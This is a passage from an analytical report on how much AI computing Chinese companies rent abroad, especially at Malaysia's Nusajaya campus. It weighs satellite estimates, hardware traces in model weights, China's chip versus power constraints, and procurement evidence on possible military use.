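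At the end of September 2026, China had 52 computing centres at home with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper's report from a conference in Hunan. How many of these centres could take part in frontier training depends on the type of chip and on whether a single fast network joins them.

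Some of the disagreement comes from using different denominators. King notes that ChinaTalk's 1 million H100e would increase China's computing power by at least 80 per cent, while ChinaTalk puts the same million at a little over a third of the total. An increase of at least 80 per cent implies China had no more than 1.25 million H100e before any rentals. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for legal imports and domestic production alone, so King seems to have left out smuggled chips.

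Comparisons with the United States have the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power, while King puts China's projected ownership in 2026 at less than 5 per cent of the American total, a gap of more than 20 to 1. If an American cloud company rents a chip to a developer in China, an ownership count includes the chip in the American total, although the Chinese developer is using it.

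Chinese totals use another unit, the exaflop, which is a billion billion operations a second. An official at a government research centre told the Hunan conference that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September, 146 per cent more than a year earlier. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives a similar figure, 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, from the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. The growth rates imply starting points of about 1,050 and 1,370 exaflops respectively, so the two counts probably cover different machines.

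Neither article gives the arithmetic precision needed to convert these totals to H100e. At 16 bits, 2,592 exaflops would be about 2.6 million H100e, and at 8 bits about 1.3 million. Even the higher figure is well below the roughly 4.8 million that ChinaTalk's November model implies for chips inside China. The official count may leave out smuggled chips and some private clusters.

### What satellites can and cannot see

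Large data centres are hard to hide, so Epoch AI can estimate their computing power from satellite and drone images. Its researchers measure the cooling equipment on and around each building. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so this equipment indicates how much power the servers inside can draw. The researchers check the result against company statements, then work out how many chips that power could run, based on the types of chip on sale when the building opened.

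The estimate for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, the largest of the sites with likely Chinese tenants, is 584,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and 473 megawatts for computing equipment in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's timeline, the first two AI buildings had 50 megawatts and about 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Four more had opened by January 2026, bringing the campus to 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100e. The last four buildings account for the rest of the October total.

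More than half of the October figure is a projection. In April 2026 the last four buildings looked mostly complete, with some construction still under way at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months for the builders to finish and another three for the site to reach full capacity, so it recorded the buildings as running on 2 October. Its latest satellite image dates from 27 March. If the tenants were slow to install servers or had trouble getting chips, the campus had much less computing power than estimated.

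The type of chip matters nearly as much. Epoch AI assumes that the campus uses both H100s and newer B300s, which do about twice as much arithmetic as H100s for the same power. If it used only H100s, 473 megawatts would support about 320,000 H100e. The figure would be lower still if some of the power went to ordinary servers, which ByteDance may be using for video and shopping. The power estimate is therefore more certain than the chip estimate.

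Import figures offer a rough check on the January estimate for Nusajaya, which amounts to about 140,000 actual chips. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough to fill the buildings then open, though the campus would have taken about half of the total.

ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, mostly at the Nusajaya campus. That campus's computing power is equal to about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of all rented computing power. Much of the case that Chinese companies use a million H100e abroad therefore depends on who uses Nusajaya.

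The three big Johor sites have about 94 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants, but Epoch AI tracks large sites. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan come to about 34,000 H100e, and there may be many rentals of that size or smaller in buildings that nobody has studied. If so, Johor's true share is lower. ChinaTalk only infers who the tenants are, and satellite images cannot confirm their identities.

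Before the November rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the large Chinese cloud companies to double the power they lease overseas to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. That implies they lease almost 2 gigawatts today. The 1.2 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would need only about 1 gigawatt at Nusajaya's average power per H100e. The rest could be for ordinary servers, space that tenants have booked but not filled, or AI chips missing from the estimate.

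### Fingerprints in the models

Examining the models is another way to find out which chips Chinese developers use. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a May 2026 survey of 4,000 popular models, found that developers seldom disclose their hardware. But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. On 12 November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported finding traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six of these models.

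Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A single starting number, the seed, determines the sequence, and the software divides the work of writing it among the chip's processing units. Chips with different numbers of units put the same values in different places. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which one of 48 units fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while one of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training then changes most of the numbers, but a few stay the same, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text.

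DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the matches on weights he had kept out of the search. For DeepSeek, he also ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and an older H100 reproduced the surviving values in V3, from 2024. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

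The other five models are DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's M3, and Ling-3.1-flash from Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company. The evidence that their chips came from Nvidia is weaker, because AMD's MI300X can produce the same layout if about half of its processing units are switched off. DePue confirmed this on a real chip.

Even a perfect match identifies only the chip that generated a model's starting values, and a developer could then train the model on another cluster. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese account, reports that two days after publication the public code covered only five sets of weights and left out V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. No outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them.

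DePue estimates that K3 and V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, and that some of the clusters cost $200 million to $300 million. At his price of $70,000 a chip, a cluster in that range would have roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips, or at most about 10,000 H100e. That is less than 1 per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. Final training runs are therefore a small part of the demand for rented chips, and experiments, abandoned runs and serving users must make up much of the rest.

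The traces of American chips in DeepSeek's V4 do not show where the chips were. DeepSeek's Blackwells are probably in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, according to an American official quoted by Deccan Herald. If so, they are diverted chips and should not count as computing power abroad. The same official expected DeepSeek to remove traces of American chips before releasing its next model, according to The Decoder. If that model was V4, DeepSeek did not remove them all.

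Alibaba's newest published models, like those of Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun, show traces of the older Hopper chips. Yet Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, names Alibaba and Moonshot as the developers that rely more heavily on overseas data centres. These could both be true if Alibaba rents Hoppers abroad, uses rented Blackwells to serve customers, or trains only its unpublished models on Blackwells. The traces cannot show which explanation is right, because the H800s that Chinese companies bought legally in 2023 leave the same pattern as a smuggled H100 or an H200 rented in Malaysia.

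## Short of chips or short of electricity: which limit computing abroad relieves

A Chinese company that moves computing work to Johor can use foreign chips there, and the work no longer draws electricity from the Chinese grid. Either could be a reason to move. Which matters more depends on whether Chinese companies are shorter of chips or of electricity at home.

### A test for the two limits

A country is chip-limited when it has electricity it cannot use for computing because it lacks chips, and power-limited when it has chips it lacks the electricity to run. Estimating how much computing one more chip would add, and how much one more megawatt would add, shows which limit applies.

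Chips can limit computing in one city while electricity limits it in another city in the same country. A megawatt runs about 100 H100 servers. If a company has an empty hall in Inner Mongolia with a working power supply, it needs servers, and more electricity would not increase its computing. If it has 1,000 servers in a warehouse in Virginia and the utility cannot connect them for three years, each new megawatt would let it run about 100 of them, while buying more servers would not help.

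Electricity can also make up for weak chips, as long as manufacturers can make enough of them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a Huawei system that joins 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable rack and is faster overall. It also uses 2.5 times as much power per operation. Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that this hardly matters in China, which they say has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints".

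### China's spare electricity

China's State Council (2026) reported that the country had 4,010 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of May 2026. That is about 120 gigawatts more than the industry figure for the end of 2025 in China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift*. Much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, so these totals overstate the power available to a data centre around the clock.

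Computing uses a small share of China's electricity. In 2025 it used 196 billion kilowatt-hours, or 1.9 per cent of the national total, according to Zhao, Fan and Han (2026), in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a cover story for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. National consumption passed 10 trillion kilowatt-hours that year and grows by about 5 per cent annually, so one ordinary year's growth is about two and a half times what all the country's computing uses. Yuan (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, found estimates of data-centre demand from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent of national consumption, and even the highest is only about half of one year's growth.

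Computing's share of China's electricity use will rise. Cuello Franco (2026), in *China's AI push is complicated*, reports that internet data services were using 45 per cent more electricity than a year earlier. A Chinese government research academy expects computing to need 500 billion kilowatt-hours by 2030, or 700 billion if AI grows explosively. But according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025), Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by then, three times what all the world's data centres will need.

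Engineers measure a grid's spare capacity by its reserve margin, the amount by which available capacity exceeds peak demand. American grids typically aim for at least 15 per cent. David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese energy, puts China's margin at 80 to 100 per cent, according to Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China*. How much of that would be available on a windless winter evening depends on how he counts wind and solar. Chinese power plants also ran for an average of only 703 hours in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the hours in the quarter and 66 fewer than a year before, as OGN, an energy news site, reported. This is weaker evidence of spare capacity, because a growing share of solar would itself lower the average.

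Local governments' behaviour is better evidence, because a province short of electricity would not subsidise chips that use more of it. In 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia began cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half if they ran on domestic chips, according to a Financial Times report carried by Il Sole 24 Ore. Technology companies had complained that chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers cost more to run. These chips need 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work, according to Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the Power Efficiency*, which cites the same report. The discount lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) a kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*.

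### Idle buildings and queues for chips

Some data centres in western China run at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), a commentary from an Australian policy institute. Since 2022 a national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing has steered new sites towards the cheap wind and solar power of the interior, and local officials competed to build them. The central government now wants every data centre to reach at least 60 per cent, and has barred large new ones in cities where existing sites run below 50 per cent.

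Idle data centres in China weaken the case that electricity is the limit, because they already have power connections. Some also contain unused chips, which weakens the case that chips are the limit. If another chip at a site in Guizhou would also sit idle, that site is short of customers.

The most likely explanation for China having both idle chips and a chip shortage is that the idle chips are the wrong ones. The Strategist describes incompatible chip systems scattered over many sites, with too little fibre and too few skilled operators. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy, found that the state allocated chips inefficiently while ByteDance and Baidu complained of being short of computing power. A developer that needs 10,000 fast chips on one network gains little from 10,000 old ones spread across 20 towns.

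There is plenty of evidence that good chips are scarce. Moonshot publicly acknowledged complaints that its Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, was too slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. Moonshot was still turning away new subscribers a year later, after the launch of K3. Huawei has said that demand at home is too high for it to expand fully into foreign markets, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a technical reference on Huawei's chips. Its customers would not be queuing for chips if they lacked the electricity to run them.

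Lockwood also records that Huawei had deployed just over 1,000 of its 384-chip systems by September 2026. Each system delivers up to 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), so a thousand of them provide up to about 300,000 H100e, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya alone.

### Where power does run short

A national electricity surplus does not help a city whose substation is full. Wang Zesen, an engineer at a subsidiary of the state grid company, told Zhao and colleagues that the problem is instantaneous power, or how much the grid can deliver to one place at a given moment, more than the amount of electricity generated over a year. Inference makes this harder because people use chatbots in the daytime, when offices and shops also use the most power.

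Data centres in Datong, a coal city in northern China, used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, more than the city's coal industry, and account for 26.2 per cent of the load on the local grid. In Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, the share is approaching 30 per cent. A large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, but a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, carried by Energy Connects, nevertheless reported in February 2026 that connecting a new data centre was "a non-issue in China". That could be true despite the slow pace of substation building if companies choose sites where existing substations have spare capacity.

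In the big eastern cities the limit is partly a matter of policy. Beijing has long set provinces targets for energy use, which gives a city that also wants factories a reason to ration data centres. National rules also cap power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. New large sites must reach 1.25 or lower, and those in the national computing hubs 1.2, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. At 1.25, cooling and other overheads use a quarter as much electricity as the computing equipment.

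PUE doesn't measure how much computing the servers do. A hall of Huawei machines can easily meet a PUE limit while using several times as much electricity as an Nvidia hall for the same work. A cap on a city's total energy use does restrict how much computing inefficient chips can do, so a shortage of good chips can create a shortage of power in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

Some companies move the work west, but an executive at a Chinese computing company told Zhao and colleagues that sending training data there over the network might take months, and that companies sometimes have to carry hard drives instead. Four engineers took data to Malaysia in suitcases for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues add that moving inference out of the east is nearly impossible, because users want instant answers.

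That seems inconsistent with other facts in the same article. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is 300 kilometres from Beijing, and a signal travels between them in 4.2 milliseconds. In December 2025 engineers moved language and video tasks running on 104 processors from Shanghai to Fujian province within three minutes, though this cut demand on Shanghai's grid by only 50 kilowatts. Bandwidth is expensive, and a few services, such as automated driving, cannot tolerate delay, but a few extra milliseconds matter little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer.

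Distance cannot explain why Chinese companies train in Johor. Johor is more than ten times as far from Beijing as Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and the data has to cross a border. If electricity were the main shortage, Inner Mongolia would be the obvious place to go. Unlike Inner Mongolia, Malaysia had Blackwell chips that a Chinese company could rent without breaking American law, at least as most of the industry understood it before November 2026.

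ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, where the servers would draw about 1.4 gigawatts. Their applications are not necessarily evidence of a power shortage in China. By 2026 American policy favoured H200 sales to China itself, but Beijing was restricting imports of the chips to favour domestic chipmakers, and both companies have foreign customers to serve.

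### Nusajaya's work on Huawei chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nusajaya has the equivalent of 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 473 megawatts, which is 1.16 × 10²¹ operations a second at 8-bit precision. Huawei's newest large system, the Atlas 950, is built from cabinets of 64 chips. Each cabinet does 58.8 petaflops at 8 bits and uses about 100 kilowatts, according to Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications*.

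Matching Nusajaya's total computing power would take about 19,700 of Huawei's 58.8-petaflop cabinets. At 100 kilowatts each, they would draw 1.97 gigawatts, a little over four times what Nusajaya uses. That power figure excludes the separate network cabinets that Huawei adds to its largest systems.

The table gives the same calculation for two other Huawei products. Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the power figure for the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 2025 system, and Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* gives the figure for the smaller Atlas 650E server. The number of Nvidia chips at Nusajaya is approximate and based on the assumption that all but the first two buildings hold B300s.

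| System | Peak speed of one unit | Power of one unit | Chips to match Nusajaya | Power to match Nusajaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and B300s, as at Nusajaya | | | About 270,000 | 0.47 GW |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 300 petaflops (16-bit) | 559 kW | 740,000 | 1.08 GW |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | 58.8 petaflops (8-bit) | About 100 kW | 1.26 million | 1.97 GW |
| Atlas 650E server | 6.43 petaflops (8-bit) | Up to 14.5 kW | 1.44 million | Up to 2.6 GW |

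The newer systems look worse than the older one, which is odd. Part of the reason may be that Huawei's 14.5 kilowatts is a stated maximum, and its round 100 kilowatts may be close to one, while 559 kilowatts is an outside estimate for a whole system. Huawei also gave up some arithmetic speed in the new chip to make its memory faster. Where memory speed limits the work, as it often does in inference, about 500,000 of the new chips would match Nusajaya and draw about 0.8 gigawatts. Huawei's chips therefore need less than twice as much power as Nusajaya for some inference, but more than four times as much for arithmetic-heavy training.

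Doing Nusajaya's work in China would take about 2.5 gigawatts, which is the 1.97 gigawatts plus a quarter for cooling and other overheads. Over a year, that is about 0.2 per cent of the country's electricity. China added about 24 gigawatts of generating capacity a month in early 2026. Even if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their rated output, two or three weeks of construction would supply the 2.5 gigawatts.

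The extra electricity would also be affordable. The Huawei servers would draw an additional 1.5 gigawatts, or about 13 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At the subsidised price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cost 5.3 billion yuan (roughly $740 million) a year, about 4 per cent of Nusajaya's capital cost, which Epoch AI puts at $17.9 billion.

A single city could not absorb such a load so easily. Datong drew an average of about 2.6 gigawatts in 2025, of which data centres used about 0.7. Matching Nusajaya's computing capacity there with Huawei chips would nearly double the city's demand.

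This assumes that Huawei could supply the chips. The 1.26 million needed are nearly four-fifths of Huawei's maximum output for 2026, which one estimate puts at 1.6 million, and Huawei already has buyers for those. Without Nusajaya, most of the campus's work would be delayed or would displace other work, rather than move to a two-gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia. The same Nvidia chips in China would have needed only about 0.6 gigawatts, including cooling. Chinese tenants' gain from the campus is therefore overwhelmingly in chips. The campus also relieves the Chinese grid, but only slightly and in a few crowded places.

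### Power and water in the host countries

Electricity is much scarcer where the chips are than in China. Peninsular Malaysia's demand peaks at roughly 20 gigawatts, less than the capacity China was adding every month in early 2026. At the end of 2024 Johor had 12 working data centres with a combined capacity of about 370 megawatts, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, a Reuters story from September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that less than two years later Nusajaya alone had more capacity than that.

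Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet new projects, and by the end of that year it had rejected about 30 per cent of applications because the developers had not shown that they would use water and energy sustainably. Lee Ting Han, a state official responsible for data centres, said that the approval rate later rose as applicants learned the process. By mid-2025 the state had approved 42 projects worth 164 billion ringgit ($39 billion). The rejections may therefore have filtered out poor applications more than they limited growth.

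Johor's data-centre boom began partly because Singapore was restricting new sites. Singapore stopped approving data centres from 2019 until January 2022, and in 2024 offered only 300 megawatts of new capacity for the near future. Data centres use about 7 per cent of Singapore's electricity, according to Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *The infrastructure imperative* (2026). Research by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in the same source, found that the average proposed data centre in South-East Asia has grown from about 24 megawatts to 106, so each approval now requires about four times as much grid capacity. Caixin Global's *AI Computing Boom Drives Data Center Expansion Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) describes the build-out as straining grids across the region.

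Chinese demand was expected to add to this. Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis forecast that the big Chinese cloud companies would be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029. That is more than ten times Johor's entire capacity at the end of 2024, but only about 1 per cent of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects China to have in 2030. Moving that load to Malaysia would therefore do little to save electricity in China, but the effect on Malaysia would be immediate.

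Scarce power also makes the choice of chip matter more in Johor than in Gansu. At Nusajaya's ratio of computing to power, 100 megawatts can support about 123,000 H100e, but only about 30,000 with Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets. Malaysia was evaluating Huawei's older 910C for a government AI programme in September 2026, according to Lockwood. A tenant paying for every megawatt on a long lease would need a strong reason to choose Huawei chips too.

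### American companies with the opposite problem

American companies can buy the best chips, but many cannot get the electricity to run them. Some utilities have told data-centre developers to expect to wait years for a connection, Bloomberg reported in February 2026. A Goldman Sachs analyst expects almost every American grid to lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" with China, Reuters reported in *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

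One response to the shortage of electricity in the United States has been to build in the Gulf. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives In The Middle East* forecasts more than 6 gigawatts of data centres there by 2030, and attributes the region's appeal to cheap energy and capital at a time when American grids have reached their physical limits. American companies go to Abu Dhabi for electricity to run chips they can already buy, whereas Chinese companies go to Johor, in Malaysia, for access to chips, because China has electricity to spare. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also invested in Malaysia, so American and Chinese companies are competing there for the same grid connections.

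## How computing abroad could serve a foreign military

Washington's main reason for restricting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is that it could strengthen China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A military can benefit from a data centre in another country by running its own work there, or by using something a civilian company made there. The evidence for the second is much stronger.

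### Three routes to military use

An armed force or one of its contractors could use a data centre abroad directly, by running its own work there. For example, a PLA research institute might rent servers in Malaysia to simulate the airflow around a missile, probably through a company whose name doesn't reveal the connection. Its programs and data would then be on machines that someone else controls.

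In the indirect route, a civilian company trains a general-purpose model abroad and brings the weights back to China. The military later runs the model on computers there, without ever logging in to the foreign site. The company may not know that the military uses its model.

The last route is for Chinese companies to sell computing to another country's military. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, for example, sell cloud computing from sites in Thailand, and the Thai armed forces could become customers. Such sales might give Beijing influence over a foreign army, but they would give the PLA no computing power. Researchers who study Chinese military procurement look only at Chinese buyers, so they would not notice such a customer.

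### What the PLA could run on rented machines

Tan points out that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions cannot rely on distant data centres because they need chips on site, but rented computing is good enough for training models and analysing intelligence.

The need for secrecy narrows the choice further. The company that runs a server can usually inspect what is on it, and a government can order the company to do so. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer providers in third countries to American ones because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. A military planner would worry about this far more than a chatbot developer would. Recent Nvidia chips can keep a customer's data encrypted while they work on it, but the PLA would have to trust an American company's design.

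This is a good objection for war plans or intercepted signals, but a weaker one for routine research. The PLA publishes many of its tenders, and Chinese defence universities openly do plenty of work on fluid dynamics, medicine and machine translation. If anyone is using the direct route, it is probably for this kind of work.

### Military buyers in the procurement records

Chinese public bodies often announce what they want to buy and who has won the contract. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed thousands of such announcements by the PLA for AI-related goods and services. Most requests for chips were for machines on the buyer's own premises, but several were for cloud computing. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours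 on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. It is a measure of conventional scientific computing, so the main job was probably simulation, with the Nvidia chips as an extra. The V100 was an older chip that the export controls did not cover, so a supplier could have met the requirement lawfully. McFaul and Bresnick do not report where the supercomputer was.

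A larger rental was certainly inside China. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract for 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) of GPU time to Paratera, a Chinese computing reseller, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). At 10 yuan per chip-hour, the price in another Chinese contract this year, the contract would cover about 230 chips running for a year. WireScreen, a corporate-intelligence company, calls this arrangement an enforcement gap because the chips stay in one building and the military sends its jobs to them, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. They would also have no shipment to stop if the military sent its jobs to chips in Malaysia.

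WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named specific chips, most often the A100, which appeared in 177. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) concludes that military buyers relied increasingly on intermediaries, shell companies and providers of rented computing. But The Wire China, WireScreen's sister publication, cautions that the records do not establish whether controlled chips reached the military. A contract award is better evidence than a tender, but neither proves delivery.

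### Northwestern Polytechnical University

Chinese universities with military ties have also bought and rented restricted chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2001. In October 2026 its management school bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to a Reuters investigation that The Straits Times published as *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. The US had begun licensing H200 sales to China by then, but it normally refuses licences for blacklisted buyers.

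The purchase is evidence that a blacklisted university can get advanced chips inside China. It is weak evidence of weapons work, since the buyer was a management school and two chips are too few for much beyond small experiments.

The university's rentals are more relevant to computing abroad. It signed five contracts with Chinese companies this year for time on Nvidia chips. Its cybersecurity school awarded two of them in January, each for seven months' use of eight H200s, to customise models and train them with reinforcement learning. Another institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan in April for time on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers use both kinds of simulation to design aircraft and missiles, but also civilian structures such as bridges.

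Reuters found little in the records about where any of the rented servers were. The prices weakly suggest that the cybersecurity school's supplier used servers abroad, where H200s are cheaper and easier to get. The school paid about 11 yuan ($1.50) an hour to rent each H200, while the management school paid about 437,000 yuan for each of the two it bought. A supplier that had paid the management school's price would need more than four and a half years of continuous rental to recover it. But the supplier may have bought its chips in China for much less, and the management school's price may have included a server.

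Other universities close to the military have looked for chips to rent. In December 2025 the cyberspace-security school at Beihang University, which specialises in aerospace and defence, sought a supplier of H200-level computing, according to NDTV's *Explained* (2025). As far as published accounts show, the tender did not require the servers to be in a particular country.

### The C4ADS records and other cases

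C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes acquired at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million. These chips were in China, so the purchases are evidence of diversion but not of Chinese use of data centres abroad.

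The examples C4ADS gives vary in their military relevance. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a state shipbuilder's design institute, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not awarded the contract. A Beijing university for ethnic minorities bought a facial-recognition server for its classrooms, which raises more concern about surveillance than about military use.

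C4ADS thinks its count is far too low, because it includes only chips that documents name explicitly. But Chinese companies rent about 18,000 times as much computing power abroad as the 56 chips would provide if all were H100s, so the university purchases would be tiny by comparison even if the count missed many chips.

Only one published set of cases involves restricted technology sought outside China. Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. "State-linked" is a broad term in China, where the government runs most universities and research institutes, and the entities that sought access may not have got it.

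There is no confirmed public case of the PLA, or a contractor working for it, running a job in a data centre outside China. The table shows how close the known cases come to this.

| Buyer | What it sought or bought | Location of the chips | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven state-linked Chinese entities | Restricted technology through cloud services | Third countries | State-linked bodies wanted access abroad |
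| PLA unit, July 2024 | Supercomputer time with V100s or A100s | Not public | A military unit was willing to rent |
| PLA Joint Logistics Support Force | $2.8 million of GPU time | China | The PLA awarded a contract for rented GPUs at home |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, 2026 | Five rental contracts | Not public | A defence university rents restricted chips |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, October 2026 | Two H200s | China | A blacklisted university can buy them |
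| Universities and institutes in C4ADS's records | 56 restricted chips | China | Restricted chips reach research bodies |

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against military use, since journalists and American officials have had strong reasons to find one. But the evidence is weak, because secret units do not publish their tenders and a front company in Singapore would leave no trace in Chinese procurement records.

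American official accounts also point to sources other than data centres abroad. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military mentions smuggling networks and domestic production as the PLA's sources of advanced chips, according to a summary by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD (2025)). In 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips and, as a separate finding, that Chinese companies were using such chips remotely in Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

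The documented computing jobs are also small. Twenty-four A100s have an aggregate TPP of about 120,000, or 1 per cent of the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A defence university could rent that much from a Malaysian provider without bringing the site near the limit, unless other Chinese customers had already used most of it.

### Companies that Washington has accused

The American government has taken its strongest action against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. In late November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, its parent and its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries on the Entity List, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed*. Investigators suspect that the company bought Nvidia processors for South-East Asian data centres and passed them to Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally and told reporters it was checking its own compliance. C4ADS (2026) found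 a network of owners who may have ties to China.

The New York Times reported that American authorities had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Barik, writing in the Indian Express, says the authorities have not concluded that she engaged in spying. Even if the report is right, a connection to an intelligence service would not show that work for the PLA ran on Megaspeed's servers, and nobody has publicly alleged that it did.

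The case of Inspur, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest server makers, has a clearer military element. In 2023 Washington blacklisted it, accusing it of supporting military modernisation. According to The Wire China, the New York Times later reported that Inspur's Californian subsidiary had exported Nvidia chips to a Singaporean company under American investigation over whether it helped Chinese firms get round the controls. The reported export does not show who used the chips. Inspur did not respond to The Wire China. Commenting on the blacklisting of Chinese companies in general, the Chinese embassy in Washington said the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far.

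Two DayOne customers are on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", but the Pentagon judges each company as a whole, so they may be using DayOne's buildings to run shopping sites.

### How a model trained abroad could reach the PLA

The case for the indirect route does not need any soldier to rent anything. It has four premises:

1. Civilian developers get computing power abroad that they would lack at home.
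2. Their models are better as a result.
3. The PLA obtains those models.
4. The models matter to its work.

**Developers gain computing power.** This is the best supported of the four. Chinese companies rent around 1 million H100e abroad on most estimates, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. In early November 2026, several Chinese companies tried to reserve more capacity because they feared that Washington would cut off access, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

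Developers would have found some other chips through smugglers or from Huawei. But they could not have replaced a million H100e quickly, because Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has.

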